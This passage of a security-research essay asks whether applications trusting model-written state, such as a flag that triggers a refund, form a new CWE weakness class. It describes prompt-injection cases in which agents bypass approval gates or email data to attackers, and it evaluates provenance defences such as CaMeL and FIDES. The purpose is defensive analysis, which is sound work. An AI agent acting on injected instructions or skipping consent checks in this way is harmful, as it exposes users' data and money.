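CWE-807 also has the most suitable definition. It applies when a protection mechanism relies on an input that an untrusted actor can modify in a way that bypasses the mechanism. The customer is such an actor, and the definition does not require her to edit the value directly. MITRE lists databases and external systems among the sources of untrusted input and adds that such input may arrive indirectly through API calls. The Codex flaw also fits because the sandbox relied on a path that an outsider could influence through the model.

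The wording of MITRE's *CWE-807* has also become less specific to browsers. In version 4.20, the description used cookies, environment variables and hidden form fields as examples. In version 5.0, MITRE moved those examples to a note on how developers introduce the mistake, so the description now applies more readily to other kinds of input.

The entry's advice fits the refund less well than its definition does. MITRE first recommends storing state only on the server, which the shop did from the beginning. It also recommends authentication codes, which would protect the incorrect flag from tampering. A developer could follow both recommendations and still lose the 480 dollars. Other advice in the entry would prevent the loss. MITRE tells developers to let users affect state only through legitimate actions, and to redesign security decisions so that they don't rely on submitted inputs at all.

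Developers learn from examples as well as definitions, and every example in CWE-807 involves a browser cookie or a forged network name. Someone who has learned to distrust cookies may still trust a field in the shop's own database, especially when the shop's assistant wrote it. The older entries therefore cover the mistake but don't make it easy to recognise in a language-model application.

CWE-807 does not cover one part of the problem. Suppose an organisation's assistant reads only internal records from authorised staff and mistakenly writes a permission into memory, much as the models did in the experiments by Cerruti and colleagues. Under Biba's rule, a decision based on that memory is unsafe because the model's judgment is only level 1. CWE-807 requires an untrusted actor who can modify the input, and here there may be no such actor unless the model counts as one. The mistaken permission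 would still be a security problem if an employee could exploit it by making a request.

That gap is narrow, and it doesn't affect a support assistant that takes messages from the public. MITRE could close it by stating in CWE-807 that an untrusted actor may be a component that has no way to verify the fact it reports. For cases outside the gap, adding an example might be enough. MITRE added an AI example to the command injection entry when it published CWE-1426, and a model-written `identity_verified` flag would fit beside the `authenticated` cookie in CWE-807.

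## Tests of whether the failure is distinct

On all three views, the payment job should not have relied on the flag. They differ on whether "improper input validation" describes that mistake, and on how different a mistake must be from known ones to deserve its own entry. Both disagreements are partly about definitions, but some points are factual, such as whether a stricter check would have stopped the payment.

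### How broad validation is, and what earns an entry

So far, "narrow" validation has meant checks of form and range. MITRE also claims to use a narrow sense of the term in CWE-20, but a different one. Its terminology note distinguishes validation, which checks input without changing it, from filtering and escaping, which change it. This distinction doesn't limit which properties a developer may check, and the entry's own list of properties includes authenticity.

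On this definition, the refund is closer to a validation failure than the ChuanhuChatGPT flaw is. The shop could have stopped the payment by checking who set the flag, without changing its value, whereas the usual fix for a script in an answer is to escape it. This supports calling the refund poor validation, but it also means that poor validation and injection are different mistakes.

MITRE adds that validation is so widespread that it is implicit in many weaknesses. An analyst can therefore nearly always find a missing check, so finding one doesn't show that missing validation is the best description of the flaw.

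There are few firm rules about what earns a CWE entry. In its *CWE Detailed Content Submission Form*, MITRE asks people to contact the CWE team before proposing a weakness, in case it already exists. MITRE prefers base-level entries but calls its guidelines on abstraction "not well-defined". A difference in technology has sometimes been enough for a separate entry. According to MITRE's *Major Discussion Points for CWE Content*, a fairly large group of entries describe weaknesses specific to one technology, such as an operating system, a framework or a protocol.

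The dimensions in CWE 5.0 make weaknesses easier to compare. For CWE-20, MITRE lists a behaviour (validation), a property of that behaviour (improper) and a type of input, given only as "input". To be more than a special case of CWE-20, an entry for model-state trust failure would need a different behaviour, such as relying on a value from a source not entitled to supply it.

### Five tests and their results

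The five tests below are an original analysis based on those dimensions, and no catalogue prescribes them.

- Content test: does the flaw survive the strictest check of the value's form and range?
- Origin test: would the same value be acceptable from an authorised source?
- No-attacker test: can the model's error cause the failure without anyone trying to?
- Patch test: did the fix inspect the value, or did it change which source the application believes?
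- Detection test: would a scanner that follows only external input miss the flaw?

The content and origin tests concern the property the value lacked. The patch test concerns behaviour, because a repair shows what the code did wrong. The other two concern technology, because they depend on an intermediate model.

Two controls help interpret each test's result for the refund. The first is the script in ChuanhuChatGPT's answers, which is ordinary injection through model output. The second is the shop's hidden price field, which involves no model. If a test gives the same result for the refund and the script, it doesn't distinguish the refund from injection. If it gives the same result for the refund and the price field, it doesn't identify anything specific to AI.

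| Case | Content: survives a strict check? | Origin: fine from an authorised source? | No attacker: is model error enough? | Patch: value or source? | Detection: would the scanner miss it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Source (proposed fix) | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not public | Yes |
| Codex CLI | Partly | Yes | Yes | Source | Yes |
| Cursor | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not public | Yes |
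| LangChain | No | Yes | Unlikely | Mostly value | Yes |
| Mattermost | No | No | Partly | Value (inferred) | Yes |
| Script in an answer (control) | No | Partly | Partly | Value (escaping would be enough) | Yes |
| Hidden price (control) | Yes | Yes | No model involved | Source | Not necessarily |

The answers about model error and scanners are inferences from how the products worked, not experimental results. The Copilot answers also depend on Wiz's account of the flaw.

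### Form, range and origin

In the content test, a check may use the value itself and limits set in advance, but it may not look up the correct answer elsewhere. For example, it may not compare the price with the catalogue or query the identity service about the flag. If such lookups were allowed, every flaw would fail the test.

Codex gives a mixed result because a range check that rejected any path outside the user's starting folder would also have fixed the flaw. The flaw remains only under checks that keep the feature as OpenAI designed it.

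In Cursor, command inspection would have blocked the attack if the allowlist had covered shell built-ins. But if the agent had permission to set a variable, the value could still be well formed. The origin test also gives an unclear result. Developers may set their own environment variables, but one that makes `git branch` run an attacker's program is harmful no matter who set it.

The LangChain case fails the content test because a check can find the reserved key in a response, but it passes the origin test because the same key is acceptable in an object that LangChain wrote.

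The script control shows that the origin test is too broad when used alone. A web page runs scripts from its developer, and a database runs the developer's commands, so the text that does harm in an injection would often be acceptable from another source. The test would therefore classify many ordinary injections as trust failures. It is informative only when the flaw also survives the content test, as in the refund, Copilot and hidden price cases.

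### Errors without an attacker

A model could pick an unsuitable folder in Codex or change Copilot's approval setting without anyone prompting it to. In other cases, an error could start the failure but probably not complete it. Cursor's agent might set a variable that breaks a later command, but it would be unlikely to run malicious code by chance. Mattermost's plugin might contact the wrong server, but data theft would still require someone who wants the data.

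The script control also partly passes. If a user asks a chatbot for an example of JavaScript, the answer may include a working script. An interface that doesn't escape the answer will run that script, although stealing someone's session would still require an attacker.

Applications that don't use models can also make errors without an attacker. If a customer leaves the camera's page open overnight and the price rises, her browser will submit yesterday's price. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that the weakness is new.

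### Filtering compared with provenance

The distinction in the patch test also divides research on defences against prompt injection. Filters check text for signs of an attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) calls this an arms race because every detector leads to a new evasion. Provenance tracking records where each value came from, regardless of its wording, and information-flow control uses that record to determine where the value may go.

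CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a Python program containing the necessary tool calls. A quarantined model reads untrusted documents but cannot call tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an interpreter runs the program and attaches to each value a record of its sources and permitted readers. A policy uses these records to allow or refuse each tool call.

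An instruction hidden in a document can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads the document. The instruction can still supply a false value, such as the wrong recipient for an email, which the policies are meant to address.

FIDES, from Microsoft, keeps the usual arrangement in which a model plans one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can then forward an email without reading it. One policy allows a consequential call to tool f, with arguments a1 to an, only if

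`L(f) ⊔ L(a1) ⊔ ... ⊔ L(an) = trusted`

Here L(f) is the label of the context in which the model chose the tool, and the other terms are the labels of the arguments. The symbol ⊔ combines labels, giving "untrusted" if any of them is untrusted. This is Biba's minimum rule with two levels.

If the shop labelled the customer's message as untrusted, the flag would inherit that label and the policy would block the payment. It would block the payment even if the customer's claim were true, because it does not check whether the claim is true. The Codex patch uses a much simpler version of the same logic.

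### What CaMeL and FIDES achieve, and at what cost

Researchers have tested both systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do ordinary tasks in simulated applications while attackers plant instructions in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of these attacks with comparable task performance.

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent, using GPT-4o. The table shows how many injections succeeded, then the percentage of tasks completed in each application without an attack.

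| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policies | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policies stopped every attack for both agents, so FIDES is no safer than a basic agent with the same policies. But hiding untrusted data lets FIDES complete more of the tasks in three of the four applications. Without policies, it allowed about as many attacks as the 20 allowed by Tool Filter, a defence in which a model discards the tools a task doesn't need.

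These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but real developers don't have a list of such fields. They also excluded successful attacks that they considered harmless or misjudged, including those that changed what a text said without changing the agent's actions, which is how a false claim in a customer record begins. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments as well as a trusted choice of tool.

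GPT-4o is also an old model. With o1, which reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But better planning can't recover every lost task, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies exist to prevent.

Garby and colleagues saw the same drop in task completion when they reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with newer models. With its policies on, CaMeL completed only 37.5% of the tasks on each of the two models tested, about half as many as without policies. It blocked every attack in the runs that finished, while a few attacks succeeded without policies.

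In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report that CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. This suggests that stronger models cope better with having to plan before they see the data. But they ran CaMeL without policies, so their figures leave out the burden that Garby and colleagues measured.

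Token overhead also varies widely. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an overhead of 1.88 times for one based on CaMeL and 29.6 times for one based on FIDES. The FIDES agent sends the whole history to its planning model at every step, whereas the CaMeL agent plans once.

### Trust that rises at a boundary

Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to the refund. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator takes the user's request, a second agent searches a database, and a third sends messages. The user asks the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contains an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outside address.

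The first two agents correctly treat the planted text as untrusted data. The coordinator then puts the summary into its request to the third agent, which treats everything in that request as its user's instructions. The third agent sends the message to Julie and also emails the applicants' data to the attacker. The researchers call this "boundary laundering". They argue that, under fairly mild assumptions about what people can ask for, any system of two or more such agents with an untrusted data source can fail this way.

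The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects anything in it that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data with a record of its sources. Across five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and setup, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents were cases of boundary laundering.

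The drop from 0.2% to zero is small, but the cause is unusually clear. Multi-CaMeL succeeds by preserving the text's origin when one agent passes it to another, without inspecting the text for an attack. The shop's record loses the same information when the payment job reads it. The comparison is limited, though, because the planted text was an instruction and the false flag is not.

### Where provenance tracking falls short

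Neither system would protect the shop without changes. CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy, and FIDES labels user messages as trusted by default. That suits an assistant that works for its user, but the shop's user is a customer with a reason to lie. Unless the shop changed the default, her claim would produce a trusted flag.

FIDES also has an optional exception that lets a policy accept a true-or-false answer from an untrusted source, on the grounds that one bit can hardly carry a malicious instruction. The exception is reasonable when the aim is to prevent injection, but it would not protect the refund, because one true-or-false answer is enough for the customer to get it. Costa and colleagues did not use the exception in their benchmark tests.

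A model's own mistakes are harder to deal with. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models misinterpret requests even when all the data is trusted. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw only trusted fields, such as amounts and dates, and changed the password because one amount looked high. It never read the untrusted subject line, which might have explained the payment. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted data had influenced the decision. The benchmark counted the task as a success even though the agent had based a security decision on a guess.

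Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a variable starts as true, and the program sets it to false only when a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, that line never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret even though its value reveals that the balance is high. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that a value can keep a "trusted" label in the same way when it depends on an untrusted condition. CaMeL also retries failed programs outside the tracked part of the system, and each failure can reveal another bit of a secret. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry, so it avoids this leak but still has the first one.

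*SoK*, a 2026 survey of attacks on agents, adds that CaMeL depends on correctly written policies and that individually allowed flows may do harm in combination.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to close the leaks, and proved that its tracking is sound. The language also has an explicit command, `endorse`, for raising a value's trust. Their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without `endorse`, the agent blocked the attack but could no longer do some legitimate tasks.

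Someone therefore has to decide which sources can raise a value's trust. The payment job treats the flag as trusted every time it reads it, but nothing in the code marks this as a decision. Having to write `endorse(identity_verified)` would give a developer a reason to ask who had set the flag.

### What a scanner would miss

A scanner that traces data only from what users and other outsiders send generally can't follow it past the model, because no line of code copies the customer's message into the new value the model produces. Every case with a model therefore gets the same answer in the table, including the script control.

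Adding model responses to the scanner's list of untrusted sources solves that problem for the script but not for the refund, because the payment job's test of the flag looks like any other comparison. The scanner can follow the hidden price from the request to the charge, but it won't report the flaw if the charge isn't on its list of dangerous operations.

MITRE's advice on detection is consistent with this. MITRE rates automated source-code analysis as highly effective for CWE-20 but doesn't list it for CWE-1426, for which it recommends testing attacks on the running system and reviewing the design. Those tests would expose the refund only if the testers watched what the payment job did that night, because the assistant's reply to the customer might look normal.

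### Whether the results justify a separate entry

The results favour treating trust failure as distinct from narrow validation, because the refund case survives the content test and fixing it changes where the value comes from. The script control differs from the refund case on both the content and patch tests, so it makes little sense to group them just because both values came from a model.

Someone who reads CWE-20 broadly can reply that the content test assumes its conclusion because it allows only checks of form and range. The refund would fail a check that also covered who set the flag. OpenAI itself says the Codex fix "validates" where the boundary comes from. The tests show that this reading puts two checks that need different information under one label, but they can't refute it.

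The example of the price in a hidden form field is a stronger argument against calling this a new class. It matches the refund example on content, origin and patch, the three tests that don't depend on technology. The two differ only in technology, so a new entry would be a child of an older one, probably CWE-807 (Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision).

A child entry would have precedent, since many CWE entries are specific to one technology. But MITRE prefers base-level proposals, and a note in an existing entry might be enough to warn developers about model-written flags. CWE's new format has a "Technical_Nuance" element for such finer distinctions.

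One result goes beyond a change of setting. FIDES treats a conclusion drawn entirely from trusted data as trusted, but Biba's rule, as adapted to models, adds a term for the model's own reliability. Neither the hidden price nor the script control requires that term.

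## How published vulnerabilities are labelled in practice

The five tests used a few cases, most chosen because they looked like trust failures. Most of the hundreds of other published flaws in language-model software have a CWE label. If trusting model-generated state were a separate kind of mistake, one might expect those labels to show it, perhaps as a group of flaws that fit no existing entry well. Two studies have examined large numbers of published flaws in this software, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

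### A study that found nothing new

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched the security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp". They found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages. Because a keyword search also finds software that only mentions language models, they read each package's documentation and excluded 33 packages, with 35 advisories, that had little to do with language models. They then randomly sampled 100 of the remaining 260 advisories.

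Two of the researchers independently assigned each of the 100 advisories one or more risks from the 2025 OWASP list for language-model applications. Before they discussed any differences, their agreement on these risks was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers took the CWE labels as published and did not test whether those labels were right.

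The 100 advisories contain 55 different CWE entries. The most common is command injection (CWE-77), with 11 advisories, followed by operating-system command injection (CWE-78) and deserialisation of untrusted data (CWE-502), with nine each. Shifat and colleagues find no evidence of new code-level weakness classes specific to language models.

That result supports the injection half of the conservative view more than the validation half. CWE-20, improper input validation, is not among the ten most common entries in the full set of 295 advisories, where 11 occurrences were enough to make the top ten. Neither are the AI entries CWE-1426 and CWE-1427, although both existed before the period began.

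### What the overlap between OWASP and CWE means

Supply Chain was the most common OWASP risk in the sample, with 44 advisories, followed by Excessive Agency with 20 and Prompt Injection with 18. The Supply Chain count is probably high partly because the sample comes from GitHub, whose advisories mostly concern packages that other developers install.

Across those 44 advisories, Supply Chain was paired with 37 different CWE entries. The two most frequent pairings in the whole sample, Supply Chain with CWE-78 (nine advisories) and Excessive Agency with CWE-77 (eight), both involved command injection.

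One CWE entry can also correspond to several OWASP risks. The 11 advisories with CWE-77 pair eight times with Excessive Agency, five times each with Supply Chain and Prompt Injection, and four times with Improper Output Handling, an average of two risks per advisory from these four categories alone.

In one advisory, for example, an attacker's prompt influences the arguments of a tool call, and the application forwards them, without constraining them, to an interface that executes them. The researchers gave this advisory three OWASP labels, for prompt injection, poor output handling and excessive agency. Seven advisories in the sample had this combination of labels.

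OWASP sorts risks while CWE sorts mistakes, so the two schemes would overlap even if every mistake were distinct. The numbers therefore don't support the conclusion that weaknesses in these applications are hard to tell apart, or that another class would only add to the confusion.

Many of the 20 advisories labelled Excessive Agency are command injections, so the label alone is not enough to identify trust failures. Finding out which of the 20 involve misplaced trust requires reading the code.

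### A study that classed 18.5% as specific to language models

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied ChatGPT Apps, examined 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*. They classed 98 of the vulnerabilities (18.5%) as specific to language models. The paper gives the share as 18.3% in one place, which doesn't match its totals.

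In the study, a "traditional" vulnerability is one that applies to general-purpose software and is not directly tied to the unique characteristics of language models. An "LLM-specific" vulnerability arises from features such as model files, prompt templates or generated output. Two researchers labelled the data. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.65 on the first tenth of the data and rose to 0.91 on another tenth after a training session to clarify the definitions.

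| Root cause of LLM-specific vulnerabilities | Number | Largest subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe handling of model files, prompt templates and datasets | 54 | Insecure deserialisation when loading a model (28) |
| Failure to validate generated output | 24 | Prompt injection that leads to code or command injection (11) |
| Flaws in platforms for operating and monitoring models | 16 | Improper access control (13) |
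| Flaws in distributed training | 4 | Insecure remote calls (2) and insecure serialisation (2) |

Most of these are known types of mistake that also occur in language-model applications. A program that loads a malicious model file without checking it makes the same mistake as one that loads any other malicious object. CWE-502 already covers this mistake, and in CWE's terms only the resource differs. The researchers acknowledge that the 16 platform flaws come from traditional methods of attack, and include them because they affect language-model workflows. Without that group, the share would fall to 15.5%.

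The two studies are compatible because Shifat and colleagues asked which CWE entries people had assigned, while Wang and colleagues asked whether a flaw depended on something that only language-model software has. For example, LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, ran Python code from the model with `exec`, which executes text as code. Wang and colleagues count this vulnerability as LLM-specific, but it is also a standard case of code injection.

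The 24 output failures most resemble the refund case. Wang and colleagues attribute them to systems that treat a model's output as inherently trustworthy, which is close to the working label, but they divide the group by what happened next: code injection, SQL injection, file manipulation, cross-site scripting or server-side request forgery. In 19 of the 24, generated text ended up as code, a query or a script, as in the ChuanhuChatGPT case. The four file manipulation cases could include a path chosen by the model, as in Codex, but the subgroup's name is not specific enough to confirm this.

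The source of the data also matters, because 348 of the 529 vulnerabilities came from huntr, a platform that pays people for finding bugs. Bounty hunters have a reason to look for flaws they can demonstrate quickly, such as one that lets them run a command on the server. A payment job that relies on the wrong field is harder to notice from outside.

### Records under the two AI entries

GCVE's page for CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, listed 19 vulnerabilities on 15 October 2026. Six were published in 2025 and 13 in 2026. Its page for CWE-1426 listed three vulnerabilities on 17 July.

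Totals differ between databases. GCVE listed 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427 in October. On 23 November, vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 17, but five of them were newer than GCVE's count, so it included at most 12 of GCVE's 19. Quoted totals should therefore include the database and the date.

With numbers this small, a few organisations' habits make a large difference. Salesforce, GitLab, Amazon and the Eclipse Foundation account for 11 of GCVE's 19 records. Sixteen of the 19 have CWE-1427 as their only CWE label, so a search using the CWE numbers for injection or misplaced trust would miss them.

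Some of the labels are impossible to check from the record because the description doesn't explain what the developers did wrong. Salesforce's four descriptions give only the name of the CWE entry, the product and a consequence such as "Code Injection". Microsoft's description of a flaw in its Edge browser for iOS is similar.

Other labels look doubtful. According to its record, MCP Calculate Server, a tool that does arithmetic for agents, passed mathematical expressions to `eval` without properly sanitising them. This is code injection, and the record also lists CWE-94. The record's title mentions prompt injection, but the description doesn't discuss how an application built a prompt. The Mattermost record about who had read a channel is also a poor fit for CWE-1426.

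### A probable typing error

CVE-2026-106020 is labelled CWE-1427, but its description involves no language model or prompt. The record concerns an installer from Johnson Controls, a maker of building equipment. According to vuln.today, an attacker who already has high privileges on the computer can change the order in which the program looks for its files, so that it loads the attacker's file instead of the legitimate one.

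The flaw does fit CWE-427, Uncontrolled Search Path Element, whose number is CWE-1427 without the leading 1. Johnson Controls has used CWE-427 before. MITRE's *AC2000 Uncontrolled Search Path Element* (2026), the May record for a flaw in another of the company's products, has that label, and NIST's *CVE-2026-21661* lists Johnson Controls as the label's source.

A slip is by far the most likely explanation, although the earlier record doesn't prove it. Either the vendor or vuln.today, which writes its own summaries, could have added the extra digit. Either way, this record makes up about 6% of vuln.today's total for CWE-1427.

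### Trust failures labelled as prompt injection

Some records under CWE-1427 match the refund case almost exactly. One concerns Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's package of tools for agents. It includes a tool that runs operating-system commands and has a "consent gate", which asks a person to approve a command before it runs. According to GCVE, before version 0.8.0 a crafted prompt could set the tool's `non_interactive` argument to true, and the tool would then run the command without asking anyone.

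The argument is model-generated state, and the security decision is whether to ask for approval. The value `true` is valid, and a developer who wants the agent to run unattended might legitimately choose it, so checking the argument's form or range can't separate good uses from bad ones. In this respect, Strands is a closer match for the refund than Codex, where a range check could have fixed the flaw. A model could also set the argument by mistake, without any attacker.

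Amazon published that record on 3 August 2026. On 25 August it published another, for a Python execution tool in the same package. A crafted prompt could forward a similar argument, `non_interactive_mode`, through a third tool that makes calls in batches, and again bypass the approval step. Amazon fixed this flaw in version 0.8.5.

MoviePilot had the same problem up to version 3.1.5. Its agent reads web pages and data about torrents, and an attacker's text in either could lead the model to request a command with `confirm_dangerous` set to true. This setting bypassed the denylist that MoviePilot checked commands against.

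One of the newer records on vuln.today also concerns misplaced trust. OpenHuman, an application with agents that work in the background on a user's Gmail, Slack or Notion account, treated any tool call made outside an interactive chat as already authorised. An attacker could email the user hidden instructions, and an agent might act on them within about 20 minutes without asking the user for approval. The application relied on the setting in which the model made the call, so this case resembles the refund case less closely.

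All four flaws are labelled CWE-1427, which covers poor prompt construction. The label is understandable, because each attack starts with an injected prompt. But MITRE advises analysts to use it only when the application neutralised data poorly while building the prompt, and none of the four descriptions covers how the application built its prompt. They describe an approval step or safety check that the model's tool calls could bypass. CWE-807, reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision, would fit that mistake.

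As with the refund, the label can change what developers fix. If the first Strands record had stated that the approval step depends on an argument the model can set, the obvious next step would have been to check the other tools for similar arguments. Amazon may have done that, since exploiting the second flaw took a less direct route than exploiting the first. The two records don't show whether the first fix also covered the direct route in the Python tool.

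### Why the counts cannot settle the question

CWE has no entry specifically for trust in model-generated state, so no vulnerability can have that label. A study that takes published labels as given can find only classes already in the catalogue. Shifat and colleagues' conclusion therefore describes the labels accurately, but they would have reached it even if some of the advisories resulted from a distinct mistake that CWE does not name.

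The small count for CWE-1426 is similarly hard to interpret. There may be only three records because the weakness is rare, or because most analysts followed MITRE's advice to avoid the entry. A large count would not prove much either, because the entry also covers dangerous text that only needs escaping.

Analysts also differ in which part of an incident they label. Amazon labelled the Strands vulnerability by its entry point, Microsoft labelled the GitHub Copilot one by something closer to the eventual harm, and GitHub labelled the Codex one by a missing check. These cases are too few to show how often similar failures are filed under different entries.

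Finally, a flaw has to reach a public register before anyone can label it. The shop's refund would probably never become a CVE record, because companies may fix mistakes in their own payment systems without publishing anything, and a loss that began with a model's error may look like an accounting problem.

### A study that could settle more of it

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by ignoring the published labels and asking analysts to choose new ones. The sample would need three kinds of vulnerability: suspected trust failures such as those in Codex and Strands, ordinary injection through model output, and flaws that involve no model, such as the hidden price field. Each would need public code from before and after the fix. Searching by label would miss suitable cases, as the Strands records show, so researchers would have to read candidate records from several registers.

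The relabelling should be blind. Someone who takes no further part would write a neutral account of each flaw, explaining where each value came from and what the program did with it. The account would leave out the CWE label and phrases such as "prompt injection". The analysts would see this account and the vulnerable code, but not the patch.

The researchers would then divide the analysts at random into three groups, each with at least three people working independently. Every group would choose one root cause for each vulnerability from a list:

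- the existing CWE entries, including CWE-20 and the older entries on trust
- the same entries, with an example of a model-written flag added to CWE-807
- the same entries, with a new draft entry for model-state trust failure

Comparing the groups would show whether CWE is missing a class or only an example. If analysts struggle with the existing entries but agree once CWE-807 has a suitable example, MITRE can solve the problem by adding a paragraph to that entry.

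To measure agreement, the researchers could count CWE-807, the other older trust entries and the draft entry as "trust failure", and everything else as "other". For example, two analysts in one group might label 100 vulnerabilities as follows.

| | Analyst B: trust failure | Analyst B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A: trust failure | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Analyst A: other | 10 | 65 | 75 |
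| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 vulnerabilities, so their observed agreement is 0.85. Some of that would happen by luck. If each analyst had kept the same totals but assigned labels at random, both would have chosen "trust failure" with probability 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, and both would have chosen "other" with probability 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.60. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the analysts achieved:

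`kappa = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625`

This agreement is respectable, though lower than the final figure in either labelling study. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of approximately √(0.85 × 0.15 / (100 × 0.40²)), or about 0.09, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.45 to 0.80. With 400 vulnerabilities and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 0.54 to 0.71. Detecting a modest difference between groups would therefore take several hundred cases, but Shifat and colleagues found only 260 relevant advisories of every kind in about a year.

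Kappa also depends on how common the suspected class is. Suppose the analysts again agree on 85 of 100 vulnerabilities, but both choose "trust failure" for only two and "other" for 83, with the 15 disagreements divided as before. Chance agreement rises to about 0.83, and kappa falls to 0.13. The low kappa is informative because the analysts agreed on only two of the 17 vulnerabilities that either of them called a trust failure. A random sample of advisories might well contain this few trust failures, which is a good reason to deliberately include enough suspected cases.

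Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. It rises from about 0.75 in the first example to 0.82 in the second, while kappa falls. Most OWASP risks are absent from most advisories, which may explain why Shifat and colleagues reported an AC1 of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.76. A relabelling study should publish the full table of choices as well as any single statistic. Fleiss' kappa also corrects for chance agreement and can be used with three or more analysts.

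The rise from 0.65 to 0.91 in the study by Wang and colleagues shows that clearer definitions can help considerably, but a training session can also teach people the organisers' preferred answer. Each group should practise on vulnerabilities outside the sample, and the researchers should report agreement before and after training.

Agreement alone wouldn't show that a label is useful, since analysts could also agree on an irrelevant one, such as the first letter of the product's name. A separate team, unaware of the analysts' choices, would therefore examine each patch and record whether it checks the value or changes which source the program relies on. A good label for trust failures should predict a change of source.

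The three views imply different results. If the conservative view is right, analysts with the existing list will mostly agree on injection or validation entries, and the draft entry will predict fixes no better than the existing ones. If older entries already cover the failure, analysts will agree on CWE-807 or a related entry, perhaps only after they have seen the added example. The results will support a new class only if analysts using the existing entries give scattered answers and the draft entry does clearly better than the added example at both producing agreement and predicting fixes. If agreement stays low in all three groups, the working label is probably too vague to become an entry in its present form.
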